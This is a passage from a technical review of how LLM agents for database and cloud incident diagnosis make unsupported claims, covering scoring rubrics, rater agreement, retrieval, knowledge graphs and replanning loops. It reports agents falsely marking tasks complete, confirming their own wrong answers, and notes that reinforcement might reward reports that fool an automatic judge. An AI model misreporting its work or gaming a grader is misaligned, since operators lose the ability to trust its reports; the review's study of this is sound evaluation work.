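The evidence criterion catches fabrications. A baseline report on an Oracle incident cited a "checkpoint delay" metric that wasn't in its data and gave an incorrect maximum for another metric. But the criterion tests whether evidence exists, which is easier to satisfy than whether it supports the conclusion. A baseline report on a PostgreSQL incident passed because its metrics were real, although the raters found that it listed abnormal readings without connecting them to a cause. Kim and colleagues found misread data in most runs, and those errors could pass the same way.

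The published scores also don't follow from the weights. The Oracle report failed on causes and evidence but passed on reasoning, which should give 0.30, but it scored 0.40. The PostgreSQL report passed only on evidence, which should give 0.40, but it scored zero. The raters may have given partial credit or applied another rule. DeepSeek-R1 32B has an accuracy of 0.83 and a human score of 0.05 on PostgreSQL, but an accuracy of 0.01 and a human score of 0.63 on the Chinese database DM8. Those accuracies are hard to reconcile with the model's precision, which is 0.10 on PostgreSQL and 0.74 on DM8, so they may be misprints. In their account of the experiments, Zhou and colleagues don't state how many people rated the reports or how well the raters agreed.

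D-Bot's developers earlier used the name HEval for a different formula. It subtracts a tenth of the number of wrong causes from the number of correct ones, then divides the result by the number of true causes. In the human version, a cause counted as correct only if the analysis behind it also made sense.

The difference between the two versions of the score roughly indicates how often a right answer comes with poor reasoning. On incidents with a single cause, D-Bot running on GPT-4 scored 0.754 for accuracy but 0.500 once people had checked its analysis, a drop of about a third. The score of a human database administrator with two years' experience fell by about a quarter, from 0.955 to 0.720. If these drops reflect bad analysis, then checking only whether an answer matches the known cause misses a lot of unsupported reasoning, in people as well as agents.

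However, the scores for incidents with several causes cast doubt on how the raters applied the rule. Adding a requirement should never raise a score, yet the human administrator's score rose from 0.487 to 0.806. The raters must have accepted some causes that the automatic comparison rejected, perhaps because the wording differed.

### Errors in causes and errors in fixes

*CloudIR-Bench* has a larger set of hand labels. Its annotators sampled 25 incidents from each of five cloud services and examined the 375 causes and 375 mitigations that three models predicted for them.

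| Label | Causes | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, without factual errors | 97 | 90 |
| Correct overall, but with factual errors ("hallucination") | 2 | 7 |
| Wrong, with factual errors ("hallucination") | 84 | 177 |
| Wrong because of faulty reasoning | 73 | 29 |
| Declined to answer for lack of evidence | 16 | 6 |
| Wrong for another reason | 103 | 66 |

Hallucinations appeared in 23% of the predicted causes and 49% of the predicted mitigations. These rates don't apply to agents with access to telemetry, because the models tested, including GPT-4.1, saw only a title and a short summary and had to guess most of the details. The annotators also judged truth rather than grounding. They compared each prediction with the provider's published account, so a correct guess counted as correct even if nothing in the model's input supported it.

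The gap between causes and mitigations is still informative, because engineers report a similar difference in trust. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) tested a read-only diagnostic agent for Kubernetes, software that manages applications across clusters of machines. The agent named the right cause in all ten staged failures. In interviews, six on-call engineers trusted its diagnoses but were consistently sceptical of its recommended fixes, a difference that a single score for the whole report would hide.

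Automatic text comparison is a poor substitute for these labels. *CloudIR-Bench* also used BERTScore, which measures how similar two passages are in meaning. GPT-4.1's predicted causes scored about 80 to 82 out of 100 on the five services, but the annotators accepted only 34 of the 125 they checked. Even the weakest model scored 77 to 79. The prediction that blamed a generic backend problem for the failed file uploads also scored well, because it repeated the symptom in wording close to the reference's.

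### How well do raters agree?

If two engineers often disagree about whether evidence supports a claim, a hallucination rate based on one engineer's opinion means little. The simplest check is the share of claims they agree on, but that share can be high by chance when almost every claim is supported.

Suppose two raters each judge 100 claims:

| | Rater B: supported | Rater B: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
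| **Rater A: supported** | 86 | 5 |
| **Rater A: unsupported** | 5 | 4 |

They agree on 90 claims. But each rater marks 91% of the claims as supported, so two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would agree 83.6% of the time (0.91² + 0.09²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that the raters could have gained over chance:

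κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.900 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the raters had instead agreed on 45 supported and 45 unsupported claims, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would be 0.80.

Some statisticians consider kappa too harsh when one label dominates. Gwet's AC1, an alternative whose estimate of chance agreement stays low in such cases, is 0.88 for the table above. At least one rater marked 14 claims as unsupported, but both raters marked only four of them. An operator can't see this from either kappa or AC1, so a study of unsupported steps should publish the whole table.

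*ARGUS* shows the same pattern with real ratings. The raters scored ten diagnostic summaries on three dimensions and agreed exactly on 25 of the 30 scores (83.3%). Kappa was only 0.36, while AC1 was 0.81. The kappa implies a chance agreement of about 74%, which suggests that most summaries received the same rating. An adjudicator then changed nine scores. Since the raters had disagreed on only five, at least four of the changes overruled a score that both had given.

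Raters can agree more closely on easier tasks. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted incidents into four types of cause using a written rulebook, and a second labelling of 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89. The *CloudIR-Bench* annotators reached 0.89 to 0.91 when they extracted summaries, causes and mitigations from Microsoft's and Google's incident reports, but only 0.63 to 0.64 with reports from GitHub and Atlassian. Both groups labelled incidents that engineers had already explained. Deciding whether an agent's evidence supports its claim is probably harder, and these kappas don't measure agreement on that task.

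There is also little evidence on whether language models agree with experts about incident diagnoses. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* used human labels to check its LLM judge but based its analysis on the judge's labels. While developing the categories and the judge's instructions, the researchers had a human and the judge label samples in parallel. This is a sensible way to write clear instructions, but agreement with people who helped shape them may overstate how well the judge would match an outside expert.

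*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a study of heavy-vehicle software, has a better design for comparing experts with models. Two experts and two LLM judges rated the same 60 items in the same order, using the same rubric and with the same information hidden from them. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before rating began and compared each judge with each expert separately. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and can treat a small disagreement on a scale as less serious than a large one. One of the judges, Claude Sonnet 5, had also generated the hypotheses, so the researchers reported the two judges' ratings separately in case it favoured its own work. But the items came from only 12 cases, and the researchers treated all their results as descriptive.

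### Measuring unsupported steps directly

None of these database studies had engineers check each claim in an agent's reports against the evidence. The following protocol would do that, using parts of the studies above.

The unit of counting is a single claim or proposed action. Someone who won't be rating the reports divides each one into these units, marks the conclusion, and records who is making each claim. "A ticket from March blamed a missing index" can be an accurate account of the ticket even if today's table has the index. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes this problem in a group of cooperating agents, one of which had stated a wrong destination. In a reading of 50 outputs from its teammates, 44 only reported the destination as that agent's claim, and six went further. The original judge looked for contradictions with the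 facts, so it could count both kinds as hallucinations. The author prepared that reading with the help of a language model and checked only one fact, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

Raters then give each claim one of four labels: supported, unsupported, contradicted, or based on an invented source. For claims about the agent's own work, they can borrow categories from *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate business software. It distinguishes an action the agent never took from a task it wrongly reported as complete. It also separates hallucinations from "assumption errors", in which the agent guesses without checking. The claim about the missing index could be an assumption error, so an operator who counted only hallucinations might overlook it.

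For each claim, raters see the queries the agent had run up to that point and the raw results, including errors and empty results. They don't see the final ticket, because an engineer who already knows that an index was missing will find it hard to mark that claim as unsupported. After recording their labels, the raters read the ticket and judge separately whether each claim was true, which shows how many right answers were guesses.

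Raw results matter because an agent may have read only a summary, as DBAgent does with metrics. Chen and colleagues tested how well DBAgent's statistical routine finds anomalies. On series of 100 readings, its best F1 score was 18.2%, where 100% would mean it found every anomaly and raised no false alarms. They tuned the routine to avoid false alarms, so it probably misses many anomalies. If a model read such a summary and reported "no disk anomalies", its report would be faithful to the summary but might contradict the telemetry. Raters should record such a contradiction as a fault in the summary, since a better model wouldn't fix it.

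**Blinding.** Raters shouldn't know which agent wrote a report or which result the researchers expect. Removing names isn't always enough, because agents differ in layout and length. It helps to put all claims into a standard format and to shuffle the reports so that raters don't see two agents' answers to the same incident in a row. Researchers can check afterwards whether the blinding failed by testing whether raters can guess which agent wrote each report better than chance.

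Two engineers first rate a pilot sample, discuss their differences and write a rulebook, as in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*. They then rate the main sample independently. A third engineer settles the disagreements, and the researchers publish both the original and final labels. Raters should be allowed to answer "can't tell from this evidence" when judging whether a claim is true. Otherwise they will have to guess, and their guesses will be mistaken for findings about the agent.

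The sample should be drawn at random from all investigations, including those the agent abandoned and those engineers found unhelpful. Serious incidents are rare, so it makes sense to sample them at a higher rate and weight the results accordingly. Claims in one report often depend on the same mistaken reading, so the number of incidents matters more than the number of claims. If about 5% of conclusions are unsupported, measuring that rate to within three percentage points takes roughly 200 incidents, more than ten times as many as Zhu and colleagues' experts had time for.

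A language model could reduce the work by screening the reports first, provided that experts also read some of the reports it passes. Suppose the model flags 50 of 1,000 conclusions as unsupported, and experts confirm 40 of them. The experts then read a random 100 of the 950 conclusions that the model passed and find three more that are unsupported. At that rate, the model would have missed about 28 cases, and the total rate would be about 7% instead of the model's 5%. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on only three cases. The exact 95% interval for the share missed is 0.6% to 8.5%, so the total could be anywhere from about 5% to 12%, even if all 40 confirmed cases are correct. Experts should therefore spend most of their remaining time on reports that the model passed.

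## Do retrieved documents and knowledge graphs keep the agent to the evidence?

Retrieved text can't ground a claim about the current incident, but it can change how often an agent makes unsupported claims. A passage can lead the agent to evidence by naming the right database view to query, but if it names a cause, the agent may repeat that cause without checking it. Researchers have found both effects, and much depends on how a team prepares and searches the material.

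### Curated notes and raw manuals

Chen and colleagues built DBAgent's knowledge base from Huawei's manuals, operating guides and old tickets. They sorted the documents into four types (settings, solutions, guides and general facts) so the agent could search one type at a time. They cut the text into pieces of fewer than 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), keeping each setting's description with its default value and range. They then used a language model and simple rules to condense the guides and tickets into records that link a symptom to possible causes and to tools for checking them. One record links long queueing times to misconfigured workload limits, lock waits and long-running transactions, and lists three tool calls that help tell these causes apart. An agent that follows this record has to check the database before settling on a cause.

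Chen and colleagues then tried replacing the curated notes with raw documentation, removing the module that summarises telemetry for the model, and making both changes together. They repeated the comparison with the untrained 8-billion-parameter model from which they had built DBAgent.

| Agent | Incidents solved | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| DBAgent, complete | 84.5% | 4.6% |
| DBAgent without telemetry summaries | 60.3% | 23.3% |
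| DBAgent with raw documentation | 29.2% | 35.5% |
| DBAgent with both changes | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Untrained model, complete modules | 22.9% | 21.3% |
| Untrained model with both changes | 11.8% | 26.6% |

Raw documentation appears to make hallucination almost eight times as common. But DBAgent learned by trial and error with curated notes and summaries in its input, and Chen and colleagues don't say whether they retrained it for these variants, though they do for the variants that tested parts of the reward. If they only changed the input at test time, some of the increase came from giving the agent material unlike what it was trained on.

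DBAgent had probably come to rely on prepared input. The two modules lowered the untrained model's hallucination rate by only 5 points, compared with 33 for DBAgent. With both changes, DBAgent also hallucinated more often than the untrained model, although training had otherwise reduced the rate sharply. The table is therefore a reason for caution about giving raw manuals to a finished agent, but it doesn't show how much curation would help a team that trained its agent on raw manuals from the start. The 5-point drop may underestimate that benefit, since a small untrained model may not make good use of good notes.

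Telemetry summaries help the agent follow query plans, which can contain dozens of nested operators, such as scans and joins. Without the summarising module, the model has to read the whole plan as text, and it may describe the plan confidently even when it can't follow it. On plans with up to 30 operators, DBAgent succeeded 95.2% of the time with the module and 76.2% without it. On plans with 60 to 90 operators, it succeeded every time with the module and never without it.

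How the agent searches may matter too. Chen and colleagues adapted D-Bot to Huawei's database and used a program to automatically match the raw documents to each incident. D-Bot hallucinated in 19% of investigations, about twice as often as a similar agent that ran on the same large Qwen model but could search the curated notes at any point. They attribute the difference to the automatic matching, which often missed the relevant passage, so D-Bot relied on general database knowledge. But the other agent also had prompts written for Huawei's system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method.

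### Noise, stale advice and the wrong precedent

Zhu and colleagues found that raw incident records at Microsoft average about 6,500 tokens, including automatic messages, status updates and leftover formatting that have nothing to do with the failure. Ten records would fill about half of a 128,000-token input. The agent has to find the few useful lines among them, and it may attribute a reading from an old incident to the new one. Zhu and colleagues argue that this noise increases hallucination, but for incidents they only calculated the volume of text and did not test an agent on it.

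An agent can also go wrong by accurately quoting a stale document, such as a manual for last year's version, which may recommend a setting that no longer exists. Chen and colleagues attribute 19% of DBAgent's failures in production to an outdated knowledge base, 12% to searches that missed the right entry, and 9% to hallucination by the model. The hallucination figure alone understates the problem of unsupported steps, because a recommendation based only on an old manual also lacks support from the current incident.

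Irrelevant past incidents are the most carefully measured problem. In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code a stream of 200 incidents in test applications and varied what information about earlier incidents it could access.

| Memory | Diagnosis success |
|---|---|
| None | 72.3% |
| The five most similar past incidents | 65.3% |
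| Past incidents that the agent chose from summaries | 43.4% |
| Playbooks, with scripts that detect when one may apply | 75.3% |

Incidents with similar symptoms often had different causes, so the most similar case was often the wrong one. When the agent chose for itself, it tended to pursue the first history that looked relevant, even after later evidence pointed to a different cause. With 200 incidents, the differences of three and seven points could be partly due to chance, but the fall to 43.4% is too large for chance to explain.

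A similarity search returns its closest matches even when nothing in memory applies. Li and colleagues tested this with 30 incidents whose causes were all new to the system. The similarity search returned playbooks for every incident, while the detection scripts returned them for nine. In those nine, the agent inspected the live system and discarded the false lead. It diagnosed 60% of the 30 incidents, compared with 63.3% without memory, a difference of one incident. Retrieved playbooks therefore seem to do little harm when the agent treats them as hypotheses to test.

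*KRCA* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 300 production failures at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. Without memory, the system ranked the right service first in 81% of cases. Plain similarity search over past cases lowered this to 78%, while a search that favored recent cases and those from the same service raised it to 88%. The three-point drop is about nine failures, which would be weak evidence without Li and colleagues' results. Both studies counted wrong diagnoses, but neither shows how many of them lacked supporting evidence.

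### From old tickets to a workflow graph

GraphMind is designed to keep the useful steps from past incidents and drop the other details. Its workflow graph has nodes for problems, actions and the operational domains they fall under. The table lists the graph's four kinds of edge, with examples of how the `batch_id` incident might look in such a graph.

| Edge | Connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CAUSES | A problem to its consequence | "Missing index" to "Transaction holds locks too long" |
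| RESOLVES | An action to the problem it ends | "Add an index" to "Missing index" |
| LEADS_TO | An action to the next action | "List open transactions" to "Read the query plan" |
| BELONGS_TO | A node to its domain | "Missing index" to "Query performance" |

A language model extracts these nodes and edges from tickets. It converts images and tables to text, picks out the problems and steps, puts them in order, and then removes redundant entries. This takes about 16 model calls and costs $0.22 per incident. The graph in the main test had 13,344 nodes.

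Many tickets describe the same problem in different words, so a program then merges similar nodes. It masks identifiers, timestamps and network addresses, converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups nodes of the same type whose numbers are close together. One new node replaces each group and inherits all of its members' edges, so an agent can combine a check from one incident with a remedy from another. If the program merges two different problems that have similar descriptions, the new node will link to remedies for both. Zhu and colleagues used a strict similarity threshold in the main test, which should make such mergers rare.

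During an investigation, the agent writes a search phrase and chooses a type of node. The program finds the closest matches and follows their edges for a set number of steps. A planner reads this part of the graph and picks actions, which the system runs as queries against live telemetry. If no action fits, the planner suggests another hypothesis and the program searches a different part of the graph.

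### The graph compared with incident summaries

Zhu and colleagues compared an agent using this graph with one using summaries of past incidents written by a language model. Both agents ran on GPT-5.2 in the same loop. They investigated 93 incidents that occurred after the period the graph covers, so neither could look up the answer.

| Measure | Summaries | Workflow graph |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions without support | 22.7 ± 8.9% | 3.8 ± 3.3% |
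| Queries that returned data, per incident | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 10.0 ± 1.4 |
| Usefulness, out of 5 | 3.32 ± 0.20 | 3.49 ± 0.12 |
| Size of first retrieval | About 32,000 tokens | About 3,900 tokens |
| Past incidents used (median) | 10 | 4 |

The ranges for unsupported conclusions don't overlap, so the graph agent very likely did better on these incidents. The usefulness scores are much closer, even though the summaries agent ran only a quarter as many successful queries. That agent may have been copying sensible remedies from old incidents without checking that they applied.

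### Better structure or more evidence?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the graph's structure matters more than the amount of text retrieved. Their experiment can't establish this, because the two agents differed in the form of their knowledge, the amount of it, and the number of queries they ran. The measure also favours the agent with more successful queries, since ten give it more chances of finding support than two or three.

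Access to the graph doesn't by itself keep an agent to the evidence. When GitHub Copilot's general-purpose program used the same graph, it ran only 2.4 queries per incident and left 42.0% of its conclusions unsupported. The number of queries doesn't fully explain this rate, because the summaries agent ran about as many and had roughly half the rate of unsupported conclusions. In a later test on other incidents, GraphMind averaged 15.1 successful queries and still left 10.5% of its conclusions unsupported.

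The graph most likely helps by getting the agent to run more queries, because many of its nodes are actions that the system can execute, whereas a summary describes a finished investigation. If so, a plain checklist might work as well. To test this, researchers could extract the diagnostic steps from the ten incidents that the summaries agent retrieves and give them to that agent as a list, with no edges between steps. They could also hold both agents to the same number of successful queries. If the checklist closed most of the gap between the agents, an operator could avoid building and maintaining a graph.

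Zhu and colleagues' test of retrieval settings supports the idea that gathering evidence matters. They varied the number of nodes at which retrieval starts and the number of actions the agent selects per round, trying 1, 3, 5, 7, 10 and 15 for each. One action per round was significantly worse on every measure. Starting from three or five nodes gave the lowest hallucination rate, and results were worse at both extremes. A single starting node may miss the relevant problem, while 15 probably bring in much irrelevant precedent. The best balance was around three starting nodes and seven actions, but this was the best of 36 combinations with three runs each, so it is only a rough guide for other teams.

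### Reinforcing paths that worked

GraphMind also adjusts the graph after each investigation, by a method its developers based on the way ants mark good trails. The system gives the investigation a quality score Q between 0 and 1:

Q = w₁ × usefulness + w₂ × groundedness + w₃ × user rating

A language model judges usefulness, and groundedness measures how well the evidence supports the result. A user's rating takes precedence when there is one. Every node and edge on the path gains the score Q divided by the number of steps, but only if Q is at least 0.8. A score of 0.9 therefore adds 0.18 to each in a five-step investigation and 0.10 in a nine-step one.

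These weights, written φ, affect which edges the program follows next time. From a given node, the probability of choosing edge e is:

p(e) = [log(1 + φ(e))]^α / Σ [log(1 + φ(e′))]^α

The sum covers all the edges leaving that node, and α sets how strongly the program favours past successes. Suppose a "query timeouts" node has one edge with weight 1 and another with weight 3. If α is 1, the program chooses them with probabilities of one third and two thirds. If α is 2, the probabilities are 20% and 80%. If α is 0, past success makes no difference.

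Zhu and colleagues reinforced the graph with 90 investigations and then tested it on 163 incidents, with four runs for each version. Unsupported conclusions fell from 10.5 ± 2.3% to 7.8 ± 2.1%. The agent also ran 17.2 successful queries per incident instead of 15.1, and took about 8% longer. If the runs are independent, the 2.7-point improvement has a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 5.8, so it may be real but could also be zero. Zhu and colleagues point out that all four measures improved, which is mildly encouraging, but the measures are related to one another.

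A second difficulty is that the system rewards groundedness and the test then measures it. If the same kind of automatic judge was used for both, reinforcement could favour paths whose reports satisfy that judge, even when the reports are not grounded. Experts who had no part in the scoring could settle this by rating the reports themselves.

The test also shows that the published rate depends on which incidents are used. Before reinforcement, 10.5% of GraphMind's conclusions on these 163 incidents were unsupported, nearly three times the 3.8% on the earlier 93. Zhu and colleagues explain that they drew each set from the telemetry Microsoft still held on the day of the test, so operators can't assume the 3.8% rate will hold for new incidents.

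Reinforcement could make rare failures harder to diagnose, because common ones produce most of the successful paths. Zhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Their method can let old weights fade over time, which would help when the database changes, but they turned fading off while reinforcing the graph for this test.

### Wrong edges and missing failures

Zhu and colleagues checked the extraction against 30 tickets annotated by domain experts. The F1 score (1 would be perfect) was 0.98 for CAUSES edges, 0.91 for LEADS_TO edges and 0.86 for RESOLVES edges. About one in seven of the extracted RESOLVES edges was wrong. An agent relies on these edges when it recommends a fix, so mistakes in them could do the most damage.

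A correctly extracted edge in a knowledge graph can also mislead an agent, because the ticket it came from may be wrong. Engineers sometimes credit the last thing they tried, or stop a symptom and close the ticket. In Pinto's account, an extraction program could reasonably record the raised memory limit as the resolution of the crashes. That record could then lead the next agent to a fix that left the cause in place.

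Gaps in the graph are a larger practical problem. They caused almost half of GraphMind's failures in production, in cases involving new services and rare faults. An agent that faces a new failure still gets the nearest old problems from its search and has to recognise that none of them fits, which models don't reliably do. Kuaishou's system starts from a general graph of how traffic, internal resources, dependencies and performance affect one another, and *KRCA* reports that a single model tends to accept those links because they look plausible. The developers therefore gave each link to a specialist agent, which looks for evidence for or against it. Both the graph and the checking improved the results. The full system ranked the right service first in 88% of cases, compared with 75% when a single agent did all the work and 72% without the graph.

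### DBAIOps and live metrics

DBAIOps, which Zhou and colleagues built to diagnose 25 kinds of database, uses current readings to choose which parts of its knowledge graph to retrieve. The graph has six kinds of node. Anomaly nodes define an alarm, metric nodes refer to measurements, experience nodes contain expert explanations, and tool nodes hold diagnostic scripts. Tags group related nodes, and auxiliary nodes add details such as how often the system records a metric. Language models draft the graph from case reports, and database experts correct it. This takes more labour than GraphMind's automatic extraction but should catch some of the bad edges.

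A diagnosis begins when an anomaly's condition is met. For slow log writes in an Oracle database, that means a wait of more than 60 milliseconds, or one of more than 6 milliseconds that has risen sharply over ten minutes. The program then follows shared tags to related anomalies. At each metric, it compares the current value with a baseline updated hourly and continues along that branch only if the value looks abnormal. The model receives the resulting readings together with expert notes, so the notes have already passed a crude test of relevance.

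Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the system and compared the reports' human (HEval) scores.

| Version | Oracle | MySQL |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No expert notes | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| No tags | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No search of related anomalies | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| No filter for normal readings | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Neither related search nor filter | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Search started from an anomaly with overlapping causes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
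| Search started from an anomaly with different causes | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The last row is the most informative because it is direct evidence that a database graph can mislead. When the search began from an unrelated anomaly, the reports were worse than when the system had no expert notes at all. But DBAIOps also uses the graph to decide which metrics to collect, so after a wrong start the model probably lacked the right readings as well as getting the wrong advice.

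The sizes of these effects are doubtful. The complete system scored 1.00 on every measure in the ablation, but its main results with the same family of reasoning models were 0.87 to 0.91 on Oracle and 0.95 to 0.98 on MySQL. The ablation probably used a different and smaller set of incidents. On MySQL, removing both the related search and the filter also did less harm than removing either one alone, which is hard to explain except by chance.

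### Graphs of the running system

Some graphs record how the parts of the current system are connected, rather than how engineers handled past incidents. *Simplifying Root Cause Analysis in Kubernetes with StateGraph and LLM* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds one from regular snapshots of a Kubernetes cluster. A model predicts what kind of object is at fault, and the program finds a path to it through connected objects and fetches the recorded state of each one. The prompt lists the kinds of object that exist, to stop the model from inventing others. Unlike an old ticket, a recent snapshot is an observation of the failing system, so it can ground a claim about the current incident.

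Grafana Labs' *Knowledge Graph as context for LLMs* (2026) reports the largest benefit from a graph of this kind. Grafana Labs sells the graph as part of its monitoring service, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The graph maps how services, infrastructure and databases depend on one another and updates their health every minute.

The company replayed one of its own incidents with Claude Opus 4.8. A customer had started putting large chunks of data into an indexed field, and the number of distinct values rose from about 2,700 to more than 86,000 a day. The index outgrew its servers' memory and the servers kept crashing, which slowed searches and set off an alarm three steps away from the cause. The oversized index also produced a burst of expensive queries that looked like a separate cause.

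The agent found the real cause in 15 of 16 runs with the graph. When it had only raw telemetry, it found the cause once and blamed the burst of queries ten times. Two other models graded the answers without knowing which agent had the graph. The graph agent needed a median of 10 telemetry queries, compared with 19 for the agent without it. In GraphMind's test, by contrast, the graph agent ran more successful queries than the agent it was compared with, but in both cases the graph led the agent to query the right things.

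Sixteen runs of one incident show how consistently the agent solves that incident, but they are weak evidence of how it would do on others. Grafana Labs chose this incident because it should suit the knowledge graph. In a second incident, the decisive evidence was a log line that the graph didn't contain, and the agent found the cause in 8 of 16 runs with the graph and 7 without it. The company takes this as a sign that the graph is safe to leave on, but with so few runs, the graph could have substantially helped or hurt. The company also says it doesn't know whether context supplied at the start might make the agent fixate on a wrong lead.

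A live graph can also supply evidence that nothing is wrong. *Causely* (2026), a study of a commercial product of the same name, gives an example in which an engineer asks the coding agent Codex for the cause of an incident that doesn't exist. Codex finds connection errors in the logs and traces them to a component that restarted 74 minutes earlier. When the product's causal model returns "no active root cause", the agent has a reason to conclude there is no incident. A search of past tickets can't supply such evidence, because every ticket describes a failure.

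Researchers can easily credit a graph with improvements that came from something else. Kuvshinova and Jin (2026), in *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents*, compared two versions of their own graph-guided agent on 19 benchmark incidents. The newer version raised the F1 score for naming the faulty component from 0.68 to 0.95. When they removed hints about particular types of fault from its prompt, the score fell to 0.70, so almost all of the gain had come from the hints. The remaining gain was concentrated in incidents where the fault-injection tool had left an object in the graph that was itself the correct answer.

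## Does repeated querying and replanning reduce unsupported steps?

GraphMind's knowledge graph only suggests checks. Its orchestration determines how many the agent runs and whether the results change the plan. Repeated querying gives an agent more chances to find support for its conclusion, but also to misread something.

### GraphMind's loop

Zhu and colleagues put one loop inside another. The inner loop is the graph search described earlier. It repeats, each time from different starting nodes, until the planner, itself a language model, finds actions that fit. The outer loop carries them out:

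1. Specialised agents run the chosen actions, mostly as telemetry queries.
2. The program adds each action and its result to the record of the investigation.
3. The graph search starts again from the longer record.
4. If a set number of searches turns up no actions, the investigation ends and a model writes the report from the whole record.

In the first round of the `batch_id` incident, the agent might list the open transactions and find one that is 40 minutes old. In the second round, it could then search the graph for long-running transactions and find the advice to read the query plan. A diagnostic plan written at the start, from the symptom alone, might not have included that check.

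The published algorithm also separates guesses from results. The planner's hypotheses go into a temporary record that the program clears at the start of each round, so a wrong guess is less likely to be mistaken for a finding later. But the loop stops when the planner runs out of actions, which can happen before the evidence is sufficient. The algorithm also has no step that compares the final report with the record.

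Replanning costs little time. In production, the median conversation had four rounds, and the median round took 7.7 seconds.

### The same graph with a single plan

When GitHub Copilot used the same graph, it planned once and then carried out the plan. It ran 2.4 queries per incident and left 42.0% of its conclusions unsupported, while GraphMind's loop ran 10.0 queries per incident and left 3.8% unsupported. Copilot averaged 8.1 reasoning steps and 2.6 tool lookups per incident, so it spent much of its effort on things other than gathering evidence.

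Zhu and colleagues say this is not a controlled comparison, because they had not configured Copilot to explore the graph repeatedly. The 38-point gap therefore reflects different instructions and Copilot's unfamiliarity with the tools as well as replanning. A loop also does not guarantee many queries. When GraphMind's loop had incident summaries instead of the graph, it ran about as few queries as Copilot.

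A controlled test would run GraphMind's loop with replanning switched off and the same number of queries allowed. It would also help to distinguish planning ahead from not replanning, since one workflow in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* writes a plan first and then adjusts it after each step.

### Do errors accumulate?

The main argument against long investigations is that each step can go wrong. If each step has an independent 98% chance of being grounded, the chance that all steps are grounded is about 82% for ten steps (0.98¹⁰) and 67% for 20. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) warns that hallucinations can accumulate and grow over a sequence of decisions, though it lists this as a subject for future research.

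This calculation assumes that no step ever corrects an earlier one. If each later step instead has a 50% chance of exposing any given error, about 96% of ten-step investigations end with no uncorrected error. If the chance is only 10%, about 88% do. Whether longer investigations are safer therefore depends on how often new observations expose earlier errors.

Mistakes in a model's earlier output can also make further mistakes more likely, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. A search of annotated agent failures found a similar pattern in 20% of failures on GAIA (general research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). These are rough estimates because judging whether a step in these tasks was correct is often subjective.

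Some evidence points the other way. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers to general-knowledge questions along chains of language models, each revising the previous answer. In chains of three, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, while factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. Errors did not simply accumulate, but some of the improvement may have come from models dropping specific claims. An incident agent that dropped its claim about a missing index would produce a safer but less useful report. The models in the study also had no live system to query.

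### When new evidence corrects the agent

A new observation can correct a wrong hypothesis only if the agent runs a query whose result could count against that hypothesis. Suppose the agent believes that the application in the `batch_id` incident forgot to commit. Reading the transaction's `state` would test this, because `active` would count against it. Counting the sessions waiting for the transaction would not, because they would be waiting whether or not the application forgot to commit. An agent could run ten queries of the second kind and become more confident without gaining any support.

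Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, studied how agents in an ordinary query loop fail on ITBench, a benchmark of cloud incidents. The agents seldom ignored decisive evidence once they had it, but much more often they never fetched it. When the researchers rearranged investigations to follow the path from symptom to cause, without adding information, the rate at which agents were right in most of their runs improved by 14% to 70%, depending on the model. Operators couldn't use this method because it requires already knowing the answer. The result does show that early wrong beliefs persist, probably in part because they determine what the agent looks at next.

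Repeated queries often added no new information. About 12% of the tool calls by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weights model, duplicated earlier ones. Most duplicates were reruns of failed calls. Jha and colleagues found no case where an agent usefully re-examined old data. Agents also wrongly confirmed their own answers. With Gemini 3 Flash, this happened in 66% of failed investigations and 14% of successful ones.

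A loop may not help a weak model. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Observability Data to Diagnosis*, tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 133 incidents. The model fully solved two in a single pass and one in a query loop. Their own system, OpsAgent, in which three agents criticise one another's reasoning and revise their answers, solved 16.5% after training. Three researchers with on-call experience gave its reports 4.5 out of 5 for consistency but only 3.1 for rationality, which covers whether there is enough evidence for the causal claims. The weakest reports had broken chains of reasoning and claims with too little evidence.

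OpsAgent also restarts its diagnosis when a fix fails, with a note that the previous diagnosis was wrong. This is sensible, but Luo and colleagues treat a successful fix as confirming the diagnosis, and a fix can work even when the diagnosis is wrong. For example, ending process 12845 would restore normal latency whether the cause was a missing index or a transaction left uncommitted by mistake.

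### Letting a program direct the search

Jha and colleagues address this problem by taking control of the search away from the model. Their system, Explanations over Graphs (EoG), uses a map of which components depend on which. An ordinary program decides which component to examine next and keeps the records. The model sees data for one component at a time, along with the findings for its neighbours, and labels it healthy, a symptom, the origin of the failure, or undecided. If a label changes, the program passes the change to the neighbouring components and has the model reconsider them.

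In the worked example, a flash sale sends extra traffic to a website's frontend, which passes it through a gateway and a processing service to the database. The database runs out of memory, and errors travel back up until an alert fires at the gateway. The model follows the errors down to the database and labels it the origin, since running out of memory is a classic root cause. An ordinary loop could stop there, and an engineer would restart the database, but its memory would fill up again.

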